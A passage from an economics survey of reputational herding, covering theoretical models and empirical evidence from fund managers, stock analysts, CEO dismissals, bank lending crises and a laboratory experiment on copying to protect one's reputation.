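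Zwiebel likewise found that most managers may avoid innovations that are plainly better than the industry standard, while very good and very poor managers depart from the standard. Managers in his model choose the standard method because it lets them be judged more accurately, which protects anyone safely above the threshold for dismissal. Success always helps them, and they never gain from failing alongside others. A board could reduce the problem by making dismissal less abrupt, without changing its opinion of any manager.

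In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), Prendergast and Stole considered managers who want to look like fast learners and decide on the same project year after year. An able manager gets better information early, so she changes her mind a lot at first and little once she has a good idea of the answer. A less able manager learns slowly and still makes large corrections years later.

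For instance, suppose a project's value is initially uncertain by about 100. An able manager's yearly signal contains three times as much information as everyone had at the start, and a less able manager's contains a third as much. In the first year, the able manager typically revises her estimate by 87 and the less able one by 50. In the tenth year, the able manager revises hers by 6 and the less able one by 14. Large revisions are therefore a sign of ability in a young manager but of inability in an old one. Young managers exaggerate what they have learned, and old ones cling to earlier decisions after the evidence has turned against them, because a big correction would suggest that they had been learning badly.

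Managers who stick to their past choices can look like they are herding if everyone in their profession made the same choice years ago. But an old manager who does this is protecting his record, and he would stick to an unusual choice just as firmly.

Finally, Brandenburger and Polak (1996), in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, studied managers who care about today's share price and know more about their company's options than investors do. Suppose a company must choose between an established market and a new one. Investors think the established market has a 70 per cent chance of being better. The manager has a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. The company will be worth 100 if he picks the better market and nothing otherwise.

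If the signal favours the new market, that market is now the better choice with 63 per cent probability, and he should enter it. But investors who trust him to follow his signal will value the company at 63 if he picks the new market and at 90 if he picks the established one, because they will assume his signal agreed with their own opinion. So he picks the established market, and the company is really worth only 37. Even after investors realise that he would always choose it, they value the company at 70, still more than 63.

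The manager has no peers to follow and no reputation for ability at stake, and nobody has asked him to conform. He makes the decision his evaluators already favour. If several companies face investors with the same opinion, they will all make the same choice, and an outsider could easily mistake this for copying. The managers would still make the same choice if each had to decide without seeing what the others chose.

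### Conditions for copying, in a form that can be tested

Reputational herding requires a decision-maker who sees a peer's choice before committing himself, an evaluator who later learns which choice was right, and pay that depends more on the evaluator's opinion than on the result. People learning sensibly from one another would also copy under these conditions. To separate the explanations, a test needs predictions on which they differ:

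- As in the bakery example, copying to protect a reputation should fall when the evaluator can't trace a decision to the person who made it, and copying in an information cascade should not.
- If sharing the blame is the reason, evaluators should punish a failure less when peers failed in the same way than when the person failed alone, for losses of the same size. If they punish both equally, people may still copy through the probability channel, but they get no protection from company.
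- People who hope to share the blame should copy a predecessor's surprising choice as well as an expected one. If only the probability channel is at work, they should be readier to contradict a predecessor who went against the common view.
- Copying should be commonest among people who know no more about their own talent than the evaluator does. This suggests that newcomers copy and experienced people dissent. Prendergast and Stole's argument points the other way, since young managers who want to look like fast learners should make bolder choices than old ones. The effect of age can therefore help to show which motive is stronger in a given profession.
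- Where evaluators judge people against their peers and dismiss those below a cut-off, people in the middle should stay close to the standard choice, and those at the very top and bottom should depart from it. Where only the best performer wins a prize, people should spread out.
- Anti-herding should leave a trace in the results. Some of those who contradict their peers should do worse than if they had copied them, even though they had the same information about what their peers had done.
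- If people are giving evaluators the decision that they already favour, choices should change when the evaluators' opinion changes, and hiding peers' choices from one another should make no difference.

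## Tests on fund managers and analysts since 1999

Economists have tested these predictions mostly on fund managers and stock analysts, because both leave unusually full public records. The records show what a fund held, how it performed and who ran it, or what an analyst forecast and what the company then earned. They also partly show how evaluators judged a manager, since one who loses a fund either disappears from the databases or reappears somewhere smaller. They don't show the signals these people acted on, and most of the disputes in this research come from that gap.

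### What costs a fund manager the job

Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 people who had sole charge of a growth fund, or a growth and income fund, at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They had 1,320 observations, each covering one manager at one fund for one year. In 242 of these, the manager no longer had the fund a year later, sometimes because it had closed. Chevalier and Ellison counted 204 of the 242 (15.5 per cent of all observations) as dismissals, because the manager had left fund management or ended up with less money to manage. Some of them may have left willingly, but few had retired. Only four of the 98 who disappeared from the database were over 60.

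Chevalier and Ellison measured performance by what a fund earned beyond what its exposure to the market would explain. A manager of average age, about 44, who did ten percentage points worse than the average manager was about 7 points more likely to lose his job. For a manager ten years younger, the same result raised the chance by 14 points. This fits Holmstrom's model, in which employers give less weight to a new result the more they already know about someone. It would also fit if older managers are simply harder to remove. Companies may also dismiss some managers to reassure investors. Chevalier and Ellison estimated that replacing a manager after a bad year roughly halves the money that investors then withdraw, which is a good reason to replace him even if the company thinks he was only unlucky.

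Among managers under 45, bad results also raised the chance of dismissal more than good results lowered it. Each point by which a young manager trailed the market raised his chance of dismissal by about 1.7 percentage points, while each point above the market lowered it by only 0.3. Suppose he is level with the market and considers a bet that is equally likely to win or lose five points. Losing would make his dismissal 8.6 percentage points more likely, and winning would make it 1.6 points less likely. On average, the bet would raise his chance of dismissal by 3.5 points, although his investors would lose nothing on average. Chevalier and Ellison found no such asymmetry among managers of 45 and over.

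A manager can avoid that kind of risk by staying close to a market index, without looking at his peers. To find out whether employers also punish a manager for being different, Chevalier and Ellison compared managers who had similar results but more or less unusual portfolios. They measured how far each fund was from the average fund of its type in three respects: how it divided its money among ten industry sectors, how much risk it ran apart from movements of the whole market, and how strongly it reacted to those movements. The table gives the estimated change in the chance of dismissal, in percentage points, for a portfolio that is one standard deviation more unusual. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 1 per cent level.

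| | Unusual sectors | Unusual fund-specific risk | Unusual exposure to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, trailed the market | +4.5* | +5.5* | +3.2 |
| Aged 35, beat the market | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| Aged 45, trailed the market | +2.7* | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Aged 45, beat the market | +0.4 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

The evidence supports Keynes's remark of 1931, since a 35-year-old manager who fails with an unusual choice of sectors is clearly worse off than one who fails just as badly with the usual choice. It goes against his stronger remark of 1936, that failing conventionally is better for one's reputation than succeeding unconventionally. An unconventional success raises a young manager's risk of losing his job by two percentage points at most, and even that may be chance, whereas trailing by ten points raises it by about 14.

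It's less clear why employers punish unusual failures more. They may infer, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model, that a manager who fails alone is probably less able. But a company that sells a growth fund has also more or less promised its customers a growth fund, so it can part with a manager who departs from that style without doubting his ability. Chevalier and Ellison give the example of Jeff Vinik, who ran Magellan, the flagship fund of Fidelity Investments. The press criticised him for investing heavily in technology shares in 1995, when he beat 80 per cent of growth funds, and again for moving into cash and bonds in 1996, when he trailed the market by six points. He left that year with an outstanding overall record. The *New York Times* attributed his trouble to "how he did it".

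Whatever the reason for the penalty, young managers behaved as if they knew about it. A manager ten years younger than average was 11 per cent closer to the norm in choice of sectors and exposure to the market, and 12 per cent closer in fund-specific risk. Dismissals can't easily explain this, because weeding out unusual young managers should leave older managers more conventional, and they were less so. The difference is modest, though. Age, fund size, fund type and the year together account for only 8 to 10 per cent of the variation in how unusual portfolios were.

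The result goes against Prendergast and Stole, who expected young managers to make bold choices to show confidence in what they know. Chevalier and Ellison's explanation is that young fund managers probably don't know how good they are and learn this along with their employers, so they have no private confidence to show.

### Fund managers after 2000

*Three Essays in Financial Economics* (Chung, 2017), a doctoral dissertation at Emory University, reports that younger fund managers took less risk than older ones before 2000, as Chevalier and Ellison had found, but more risk after 2000. Chung studied 5,640 managers of American share funds from 1992 to 2014, taking their ages mostly from public records. Chung measured risk mainly by tracking error, the typical size of the monthly gap between a fund's return and the return its benchmark would predict.

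Job security had changed in the same direction. A manager's yearly chance of dismissal doubled, from 7 per cent before 2000 to 14 per cent afterwards. Dismissal here includes anyone who ends up with fewer funds and most of those who leave with much less money. It also came to depend more on recent results, almost entirely for experienced managers. After 2000, a one-point drop in yearly performance raised the chance of dismissal by 3.3 per cent for experienced managers and by 0.56 per cent for inexperienced ones. The rewards for success shrank for everybody. For a fund in the top fifth, moving up one percentile in the yearly rankings increased its assets by 2.2 per cent before 2000 and by only 1.3 per cent afterwards.

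This is good evidence for career concerns in general. Caution shifted from young managers to older ones when the risk of dismissal did, which would be unlikely if young managers were cautious only because they were timid, or older ones bold only because they were rich. But it doesn't fit well with Holmstrom's explanation of why young managers should be at greater risk. Employers have seen many results from a 55-year-old, so one more should hardly change their opinion, yet they reacted to it about six times as strongly as to a young manager's. Perhaps employers had been too patient with older managers and became less so when index funds began to take their customers. Whatever the reason, age is a poor proxy for career concerns unless one also knows whose job depends on the next result.

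Chung's evidence has some weak points, and it supports the change of direction better than the size of that change. Tracking error measures distance from a benchmark, not from other managers, so it is a better measure of caution than of copying. The dissertation also puts the gap between the average junior and senior manager at 0.43 percentage points in one place and 0.83 in another, against an average tracking error of a little over one per cent a month. With another measure, which compares a fund's holdings with its benchmark's, the difference before 2000 was not statistically significant.

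A larger set of career records also suggests that older managers had lost whatever protection they had. Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche (*Performance Isn't Everything*, 2014, revised until 2020 with data to the end of 2016) found that older managers were less likely to gain responsibilities and more likely to lose them than younger managers with similar jobs and similar past performance. They also compared newcomers who had started managing the same fund together in the same month, and so had identical records. The women were significantly more likely than the men to lose the job without getting another fund. So employers' opinions rest on more than the record, which matters for every model in which evaluators learn from results. A manager who wonders how a failure will look also has to allow for what his employer already thinks of people like him.

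Newcomers may also have something to gain by taking risks. *An Equilibrium Model of Career Concerns, Investment Horizons, and Mutual Fund Value Added* (van Binsbergen, Han and colleagues, 2021) models a market in which short-term strategies quickly show whether a manager has skill. A newcomer who does well with such a strategy gains a career. If he does badly, he leaves an industry where he had little to lose. Many new and unskilled managers therefore crowd into short-term strategies and drive down the returns, while a few experienced and skilled ones make money over longer periods. The model is about investment horizons, not copying, but it is more consistent with Chung's bold young managers than with the cautious ones of the early 1990s.

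### Analysts, forecasters and newsletters

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and the average of the current forecasts for a company is called the consensus. A bold forecast is one that departs from the consensus. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) studied American forecasts from 1983 onwards and found penalties much like those Chevalier and Ellison had found. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts than experienced analysts who had been equally accurate.

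The behaviour fits these incentives. Chevalier and Ellison report that, in an earlier version of this work, younger analysts stayed closer to the consensus and tended to publish after their older colleagues. They also describe Owen Lamont's study of macroeconomic forecasters from 1971 to 1989, who moved further from the consensus as they aged. In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (2005), Clement and Tse found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate in the past, worked for a large brokerage or had long experience, and less likely if they followed many industries.

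Studies of other professions have found that less experienced people take more risk. Chung lists five studies with this result, including John Graham's 1999 work on investment newsletters, and three in which the more experienced took more risk, including Lamont's and Chevalier and Ellison's.

Experience is a weaker test of the theory than it seemed, because the theory allows it to make people either bolder or more timid. Experience may teach people how good they are, which should make them bolder, as Avery and Chevalier found in their model. But with experience, successful people also gain a reputation to protect. In the 1990 model with perfectly correlated signals, open disagreement harms a highly regarded manager far more than a poorly regarded one. A well-known newsletter editor could therefore have more reason to conform than an unknown one. Anyone who finds that experienced people are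 bolder, or more timid, still has to show which of these two effects caused it.

### Why closeness to the consensus proves little

Analysts' forecasts would move closer together even if nobody worried about their reputation, because analysts read the same company reports and later analysts read earlier forecasts.

Suppose the consensus forecast for a company's earnings is $2.00 a share. An experienced analyst's own research points to $2.20 and is about as reliable as the consensus, so her best estimate is halfway between, at $2.10. A new analyst's research also points to $2.20 but is only a quarter as reliable, so it deserves a weight of one fifth and his best estimate is $2.04. Both analysts publish what they believe. The new analyst is closer to the consensus because his research is less reliable, but a researcher who measured only how far each forecast was from the consensus could mistake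 this for fear of standing out.

The same doubt applies to Clement and Tse's results. Analysts who have a good record, work for a large brokerage and follow few industries probably have better information, which should make them bolder.

If analysts forecast honestly, the company's earnings will on average match their forecasts. Suppose the consensus is $2.00 and the experienced analyst's best estimate is $2.10, but she shades her forecast to $2.05 to stay near the others. Over many such cases, earnings will average about $2.10, twice as far from the consensus as her forecasts. If she exaggerates and publishes $2.20, earnings will on average be only half as far from the consensus as her forecasts. The ratio of the earnings' distance from the consensus to the forecasts' distance therefore measures how much analysts shade or exaggerate, without any need to see their research.

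Applying this method to I/B/E/S, a large database of analysts' forecasts, shows that analysts on average exaggerated their differences from the consensus by a factor of about 2.4, which is the opposite of herding. In the example, the experienced analyst would publish $2.24 instead of $2.10, and the beginner just under $2.10 instead of $2.04. The beginner would still be much nearer the consensus, so inexperienced analysts can stay close to it, as Hong and colleagues found, while exaggerating as much as everyone else.

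A shock that hits all companies at once could distort this estimate. If a recession arrives without warning, nearly all forecasts will be too high, whatever the analysts intended. Another method deals with this by counting how many forecasts turn out too high or too low. If forecasts are honest and the year is ordinary, about half of those above the consensus should turn out too high and about half of those below it too low. In a bad year, perhaps 70 per cent of the forecasts above the consensus are too high and only 30 per cent of those below it are too low, but the two figures still average 50. Herding pushes the average below 50 because analysts stop short of where their evidence points, and exaggeration pushes it above 50. Economists who applied this method to earnings forecasts also found exaggeration.

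Analysts might exaggerate to look able or to win a contest, as theories of anti-herding propose. They might also do it to earn commissions for their brokerages, since a forecast that repeats the consensus gives clients no reason to trade. Or they may think too highly of their own research, perhaps because they take credit for their successes and blame bad luck for their failures. Overconfident analysts exaggerate without meaning to, because they publish what they believe.

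This also suggests another explanation for the penalty that Hong and colleagues found. An employer who knows that analysts exaggerate has good reason to distrust a bold forecast from someone with a short record. Employers would then be punishing beginners for being too sure of themselves, and beginners who respond by moving nearer the consensus might be publishing better forecasts.

Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Earnings Forecasts*, tried to separate the influence of one analyst on another from news that reaches both. By their estimate, when an analyst publishes a forecast ten cents above a colleague's latest one, the colleague raises hers by two to four cents. Analysts with better reputations had more influence on others, and habitual optimists had less, as one would expect if analysts learn from one another and know whom to trust. Cohn and Juergens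 found no support for herding driven by career concerns or for anti-herding. Influential analysts were, however, more likely to appear later in the All-Star rankings and to move to more prestigious employers.

Lin (2024), in *Analyst Distraction and Herding in Stock Recommendations*, found that analysts herd less in their buy and sell recommendations when events at other companies they cover temporarily distract them. An analyst can only copy colleagues whose work he has read, so distraction could reduce copying. If reputation were the main motive, a distracted analyst would want the protection of the crowd even more, and could get it by glancing at the average recommendation. The result therefore fits better with ordinary mutual influence, although it does not rule out a reputational motive.

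The cleanest way to measure influence is to randomize what people can see. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* measured what information each forecaster of company earnings had and varied it at random. This design rules out shared information as the reason forecasters agree, but it doesn't show why they let others sway them. To isolate reputation, an experimenter would also have to vary whether anyone could trace a forecast to the person who made it.

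### When boldness pays

Employers treat analysts who forecast above the consensus differently from those who forecast below it. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, related analysts' forecasts to their later moves between brokerages. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a high-status brokerage. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers.

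The reason is probably commercial. Many brokerages also do underwriting, which means helping companies sell new shares, and those companies like optimistic forecasts. Hong and Kubik found that careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism for analysts who covered shares their own brokerage had underwritten. The same was true of analysts in general during the stock market mania of the late 1990s.

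Analysts' forecasts lean the same way. Analysts give their own information too much weight when it is more favourable than the consensus and too little when it is less favourable. Someone who studied only the pessimists would therefore conclude that analysts stay close to the consensus, while studying only the optimists would suggest the opposite.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, managers copy their peers whether those peers are optimistic or pessimistic. An employer who forgives bold optimists but not bold pessimists prefers optimism, so his analysts behave more like the manager in Brandenburger and Polak's model, who makes the decision investors already favour. A general penalty for boldness may therefore be an average of two different penalties, or even of a penalty and a reward, and a study must separate optimistic from pessimistic deviations to tell them apart.

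### An experiment in which subjects set the wages

The best-supported prediction in field tests is that unusual choices are penalized, at least for young fund managers in the early 1990s and inexperienced analysts. The claim that newcomers copy and veterans dissent has not held up as a general rule, and the average analyst exaggerates differences from the consensus. These results do not settle whether anybody copies to protect a reputation, because researchers in the field cannot observe people's signals or all their incentives, both of which a laboratory experiment can supply.

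Roider and Voskort (2016), in *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets*, ran an experiment with 90 people, mostly students, at the University of Heidelberg in 2011. Three investors took turns buying either asset A or asset B. One asset would turn out to be worth 10 points and the other nothing, with equal chances. Each investor saw what earlier investors had bought and received a signal about which asset would pay. The signal was right 90 per cent of the time for half of the investors, the able ones, and 50 per cent of the time for the rest. Investors did not know which group they were in.

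Prices rose with demand, which removed the ordinary reason for an information cascade. If the first two investors had bought A, the third had to pay 9.3 for A and 3.0 for B. If his own signal favoured B, it cancelled out one of the earlier purchases, leaving A with a 70 per cent chance of being the good asset. A was then worth 7 to him and B was worth 3, so he would break even on B but lose 2.3 on average if he copied the others and bought A. An investor who cared only about trading profits would follow his own signal.

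Everyone played a round on these terms. In a second round, six people in each session became employers. After seeing all the purchases and which asset had paid off, they bid to hire the investors, and each investor received the highest bid as his wage. The winning employer got 20 points if the investor was able and nothing otherwise.

The design follows a model by Amil Dasgupta and Andrea Prat, which predicts that the third investor will now copy. If the other two bought A and he buys B, his wage should be 12.9 if he is right and 3.3 if he is wrong. He will probably be wrong, so his expected wage is about 6.2. If everyone in his position copies, employers learn nothing from his choice and should pay him 10 whatever happens. Copying loses him 2.3 on the purchase but still leaves him about 1.5 points better off.

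The employers made no visible difference to copying. Sixty people were investors in both rounds. In each round, they decided twice what to do as the third investor when their own signal contradicted two matching purchases. They copied in 57 of 120 decisions without employers and in 50 of 120 with them. The difference is not statistically significant, and the theory predicts more copying with employers. Even with no reputation at stake, people followed the trend at a cost to themselves nearly half the time, which Roider and Voskort attribute to plain imitation.

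They also found that the employers may have had so little effect because the first two investors often didn't follow their signals as they were supposed to. Even when the second investor's signal agreed with what the first had bought, he chose the other asset 11 to 15 per cent of the time. Two matching purchases were therefore weaker evidence than the theory assumes, and someone who went against them was less likely to be wrong. Given how people actually behaved and what the employers paid, the third investor would have lost by copying. The experiment shows that reputational herding is fragile, because it depends on everyone trusting that the people before them acted on their own evidence. It provides less evidence about what happens when that trust exists.

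The design has other limits. The round with employers always came second, so any effect of practice cannot be separated from the effect of reputation. At 20 euro cents a point, the predicted gain from copying was about 30 cents, a much smaller incentive than keeping a job. The signals were also independent, so the experiment tested the probability channel but left out the correlated mistakes that give Scharfstein and Stein's managers their reason to fail together.

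In theory, a third investor who copied and failed should have kept his full 10 points. Employers bid an average of only 3.40 points for a third investor who had bought the wrong asset along with both predecessors, but this was more than the 2.37 they bid for third investors who failed in any other way. The winning bids, which set the actual wages, averaged 10.10 and 6.80 respectively.

The gap was widest for investors who had contradicted two matching purchases and turned out wrong. The 22 employers who had not consistently copied in the first round bid 1.80 on average for the lone failure and 3.36 for the shared one. The 8 who had consistently copied bid 1.38 and 3.50. Both groups were small, and their bids varied widely. But employers had reason to bid less for a lone failure, because so many third investors had copied that a shared failure was weaker evidence of low ability. Roider and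 Voskort calculated that well-informed employers should have paid 1.1 points more for a shared failure than for a lone one, almost exactly the difference in the average bids.

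## Whether failing together is punished less: chief executives, banks and public managers

In the Heidelberg experiment, the students who played employers bid a little more for an investor who had failed alongside others than for one who had failed alone. For Scharfstein and Stein's theory to hold, real evaluators must do the same when jobs and salaries are at stake. Researchers can test this on a large scale with company boards, because a recession or a price collapse sometimes hurts a whole industry at once, and they can count how many chief executives lose their jobs afterwards.

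### Judging a manager against his peers

Relative performance evaluation means judging a manager's results against those of peers who faced the same shock. Suppose a chemical company's shares fall 30 per cent in a year. If other chemical companies' shares fell 25 per cent, the board can attribute only about 5 points of the loss to the company itself. If the others rose 10 per cent, the company did 40 points worse than its rivals.

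Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, explain why a rational board would make this comparison when it sets pay. A company's performance depends on the chief executive's actions, on luck that shareholders can observe (such as the price of crude oil), and on luck that nobody can observe. He can't move the oil price, so tying his pay to it gives him no reason to work harder. It also makes his income less certain, so if he is risk-averse he will want higher average pay. Shareholders therefore do best to subtract the observable luck and pay him for the rest. A board deciding whether to keep him should subtract it too, because the oil price doesn't reflect his ability.

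If boards subtracted the industry's whole gain or loss when judging a chief executive, one whose company lost 30 per cent along with its industry would be as safe as one whose company gained 10 per cent along with its industry. This protection would exist even if able people's mistakes were unrelated, so it doesn't depend on Scharfstein and Stein's reasoning about correlated signals. It can still give chief executives a reason to copy their rivals, because companies that do the same things usually get similar results.

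### Dismissals after an industry slump

Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, tested whether boards ignore industry performance when they dismiss chief executives. They classified 3,365 changes of chief executive at 3,042 companies from 1993 to 2009, 875 as forced and the rest as voluntary. They then split each company's share return into the part predicted by its industry's return and the remainder. Both parts affected dismissals. If boards ignored industry performance, only the remainder would. A forced departure was twice as likely when the industry part was at its 10th percentile as when it was at its 90th.

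Boards did make some allowance for the industry, according to estimates in the *Internet Appendix* to Jenter and Kanaan's paper (2014). In one estimate, a company whose shares did 20 points worse for reasons of its own was about 66 per cent more likely to dismiss its chief executive. If the industry accounted for the 20 points, the increase was about 37 per cent. Across the estimates based on share prices, a loss caused by the industry counted between about half and four-fifths as much as a loss of the company's own. In those based on operating profit relative to assets, the two counted about equally.

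Industry slumps mainly hurt chief executives who were already behind their peers. Jenter and Kanaan studied the share price reaction to 791 dismissals, and in 659 of them the company had trailed its industry over the previous twelve months. Of these, 389 came when the industry was doing worse than the median and 270 when it was doing better. Among chief executives who were ahead of their industry, 71 were dismissed when it was doing worse than the median and 61 when it was doing better. A banker of 1931 who did as badly as his peers may therefore have been fairly safe, but one who did slightly worse was in more danger than if he had trailed them by the same amount in a boom.

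Boards might have good reasons for dismissing more chief executives in a slump. In an industry with a few large companies, one chief executive's decisions can damage his rivals, so the industry's poor results are partly his fault. But the rise in dismissals was also large among companies worth less than 1 per cent of their industry, which are too small to do such damage. A board may also learn more about its chief executive in a downturn. If so, the rise should be largest among new chief executives, whom boards know least, but Jenter and Kanaan found no sign of this.

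The possibility that an industry in trouble needs different skills is harder to rule out. *CEO Turnover in a Competitive Assignment Framework* (2010) presents a model in which boards can act efficiently by responding to the industry's results as well as the company's own. A board might then replace a manager who is good at expansion with one who is better at closing factories, without blaming the first. Alternatively, boards may mistake bad luck for bad management. Share prices don't show which explanation is right. After the dismissal of a chief executive who had trailed his industry, the company's shares fell about 1.6 per cent over three days in poor industry years and 1.9 per cent in good ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

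Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, doubt that an industry's results affect whether its chief executives are fired. Companies seldom announce that they have fired their chief executive, so researchers usually rely on press reports. When the reports give no reason, researchers treat departures before the age of 60 as forced and later ones as voluntary. Journalists may be quicker to call a departure forced when results are poor, even if the real reason is the same. A few extreme annual share returns can also strongly influence the estimates. Fee and colleagues varied the definition of a forced departure and how they measured returns, for example by replacing each return with its rank. A company's own poor results raised the chance of a departure in every version, but the effect of the industry's results mostly disappeared. They concluded that full relative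 performance evaluation, in which boards discount industry-wide results entirely, is a reasonable description of what boards do.

Press labels alone probably can't account for Jenter and Kanaan's result. If journalists had merely called more departures forced in bad industry years, voluntary departures should have become noticeably rarer, but in the appendix they hardly changed. The objection about extreme returns is harder to answer, though the dispute is only about how much boards forgive. If Fee and colleagues are right, a loss shared with the whole industry doesn't put a chief executive's job at greater risk. If Jenter and Kanaan are right, it does, but less than a loss of his own would, at least when the board looks at share prices. Both views are compatible with Keynes's weaker remark of 1931.

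### Pay for luck

Bertrand and Mullainathan found much less filtering in pay. They first studied the 51 largest American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. The price of crude oil swung widely in those years for reasons no American chief executive controlled, such as Saudi Arabia's decision to raise output at the end of 1985. When shareholders' wealth rose by 1 per cent, the chief executive's pay rose by about 0.38 per cent in general, and by about 0.35 per cent when the oil price had caused the gain.

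They found the same pattern among 792 large corporations from 1984 to 1991 when they instead measured luck by exchange-rate movements that changed import competition and by the average results of the rest of the industry. Boards rewarded chief executives for luck even in salaries and bonuses, which the boards could have adjusted each year to remove its effect.

Part of the reason may be that some chief executives largely set their own pay and are held back mainly by the fear of attracting shareholders' attention. Shareholders watch less closely in good years, whatever the cause of the good results. Bertrand and Mullainathan call this skimming, and they tested it by looking at who sat on the board. One additional board member with more than 5 per cent of the shares reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33 per cent.

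At the oil companies, bad luck affected pay less than good luck did. Pay and the oil price moved in the same direction in 12 of 17 years, and in the other five the price fell but pay rose. In the larger sample, pay also responded more to good industry years than to bad ones when the researchers measured results by accounting profit, but they couldn't confirm this with share values. A chief executive may therefore keep his pay when his whole industry is losing money, but if the reason is skimming, his pay doesn't reflect a careful judgment of his ability by the board. A more vigilant board would pay him less for luck in good years without having to blame him for bad ones.

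Good years also give a chief executive a reason to stay with the crowd. Bertrand and Mullainathan stress that their estimates measure the average company's response to a shock, so an oil executive who did exactly what his peers did was rewarded when the oil price rose, even if he had not foreseen the rise.

### Bankers who admit losses together

Chief executives usually can't decide when a slump becomes visible, but bankers have some control because a bank can keep a bad loan looking healthy for a while. Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, used this to explain why banks loosen and tighten their lending together, when they should lend to any borrower whose project is worth more than it costs.

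He assumed that bankers care about their short-term reputation. According to *Portfolio and financing adjustments for US banks* (2006), he also assumed that they can manipulate reported earnings for a time, and that investors care more about a banker's ability in normal years than in a recession, when they expect everyone to do badly.

Suppose a builder owes a bank 100 and can't pay. If the bank calls in the loan now, it recovers 70 and reports a loss of 30. If it lends him another 10 to cover his interest, the loan looks sound for a year, but the bank then recovers 75 of the 110 and loses 35. Shareholders would be better off if the bank called in the loan now.

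Suppose half of all bankers are able, and that in an ordinary year 10 in 100 able bankers and 50 in 100 less able ones have a loan like this. Of every 60 bankers with such a loan, 10 are able, so a banker who admits his loss sees his reputation fall from 0.50 to 0.17. He therefore lends the builder the extra 10 to hide the loss. As in the 1990 model, the practice survives even though investors may well know about it. If all bankers hide their losses, a reported profit is no evidence of ability and everyone stays at 0.50, but a banker who admits a loss still falls to 0.17.

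Then the property market collapses, and 80 in 100 bankers of both types have bad loans. A loss is no longer evidence of low ability, so a banker who admits one stays at 0.50. Hiding it would cost the shareholders 5 without helping him, so he reports it and stops lending to builders. Investors may not know at first how bad the market is, and they learn this partly from banks' reports, so each bank that admits a loss makes it safer for the next one to do so.

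In this account, credit stays easy for too long because bankers with bad loans keep financing projects that lose money. Credit then tightens everywhere at about the same time. Rajan's bankers choose when to report a loss and wait until other banks will be reporting losses too, whereas B copies an investment.

Rajan examined the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s and judged it consistent with his theory. The region's banks had moved together. During the property boom before the crisis, construction lending grew by 332 per cent at commercial banks and 922 per cent at savings banks. Many of these banks then reported losses within a short period.

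Bankers' concern for their reputations is only one possible cause. The same fall in property prices hit all these banks. Between 1988 and the middle of 1990, government examiners also made 51 inspections of 35 publicly traded banking companies in New England, and lowered the rating in 29 of them. In the quarters of those downgrades, the banks reported significantly lower returns and set aside significantly more for loan losses. Examiners who inspect many banks during the same slump can bring many losses into the open at once, even if bankers don't care what investors think of them. Showing Rajan's mechanism at work would require finding that, of two banks with equally bad loans, the one whose rivals had already reported losses reported its own sooner.

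### When a rescue makes it pay to fail together

Banks also have a reason besides reputation to fail together. A healthy rival can buy a single failed bank, but if many fail at once, few buyers are left and the regulator may prefer to rescue the failed banks. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer modelled this in *Too Many to Fail* (2007).

Suppose two banks each lend to either shipping or farming. Each sector has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing, independently of the other, and a bank fails if its sector collapses. If only one bank fails, its owners get nothing and the survivor gains 3 by buying it at a bargain price. If both fail, the regulator rescues them, and each bank's owners keep 8.

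If the banks choose different sectors, both fail only 1 per cent of the time, and each has a 9 per cent chance of being the lone survivor. The rescue and the bargain are then worth an average of 0.35 to each bank (0.08 for the rescue and 0.27 for the bargain). If both choose shipping, both fail 10 per cent of the time, and a rescue worth 8 is worth an average of 0.80 to each. Each bank's chance of failing is the same either way, so both prefer the same sector. Their choice raises the chance that the whole banking system fails from 1 to 10 per cent.

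In this example, the banks choose the same sector whenever the rescue is worth more to them than the bargain. The regulator could remove the incentive if banks believed a promise never to rescue anyone, but they won't, because a rescue is the best option left once both banks have failed. Acharya and Yorulmazer also found that small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large ones. A small bank may be unable to afford a large failed rival, so it gains little from being the survivor.

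The banks would still make the same loans even if the regulator knew exactly how able each banker was, or if bankers' decisions were anonymous. A rescue pays the owners because many banks are in trouble at once, whereas in Rajan's model the banker keeps his standing because investors think they can learn little about him from his loss. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, treat reputational herding as part of a wider class of cases in which one person's action changes what another gains from the same action. The rescue belongs to that class but isn't reputational. A banker might have both motives in the same year, and his loan book would look the same whichever was stronger.

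### Managers who say they protected themselves

Unlike the studies above, *C.Y.A.* (2019), by Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer, surveyed decision-makers about their own thinking. It covered 950 managers in a public administration. It counted a decision as defensive if the manager believed one option was best for the organisation but chose another because it would protect him if things went wrong. The managers reported how many of their ten most important decisions of the past year had been defensive.

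About 80 per cent of the managers surveyed reported at least one defensive decision, and on average about a quarter of the decisions were defensive. Managers reported more defensive decisions where they expected blame for an error, and fewer where they felt able to talk about errors openly.

These figures depend on what managers remembered and were willing to admit. Some may have kept quiet about embarrassing decisions, which would make the true share higher. Others may have described an ordinary compromise as self-protection, or decided only afterwards that the rejected option had been the best one, and nobody checked whether it would have worked out better. The link with blame is a correlation within a single organisation, and a manager who is unhappy at work might complain about both blame and self-protective decisions.

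The question also covered more than copying, since a manager can protect himself on his own by commissioning another report or following a procedure to the letter. But the answers do support an assumption that the records of funds and companies can't test, that people knowingly choose what they think is the worse option. Many of these managers knew they were doing this, whereas Keynes thought the bankers of 1931 had stopped noticing what they were doing.

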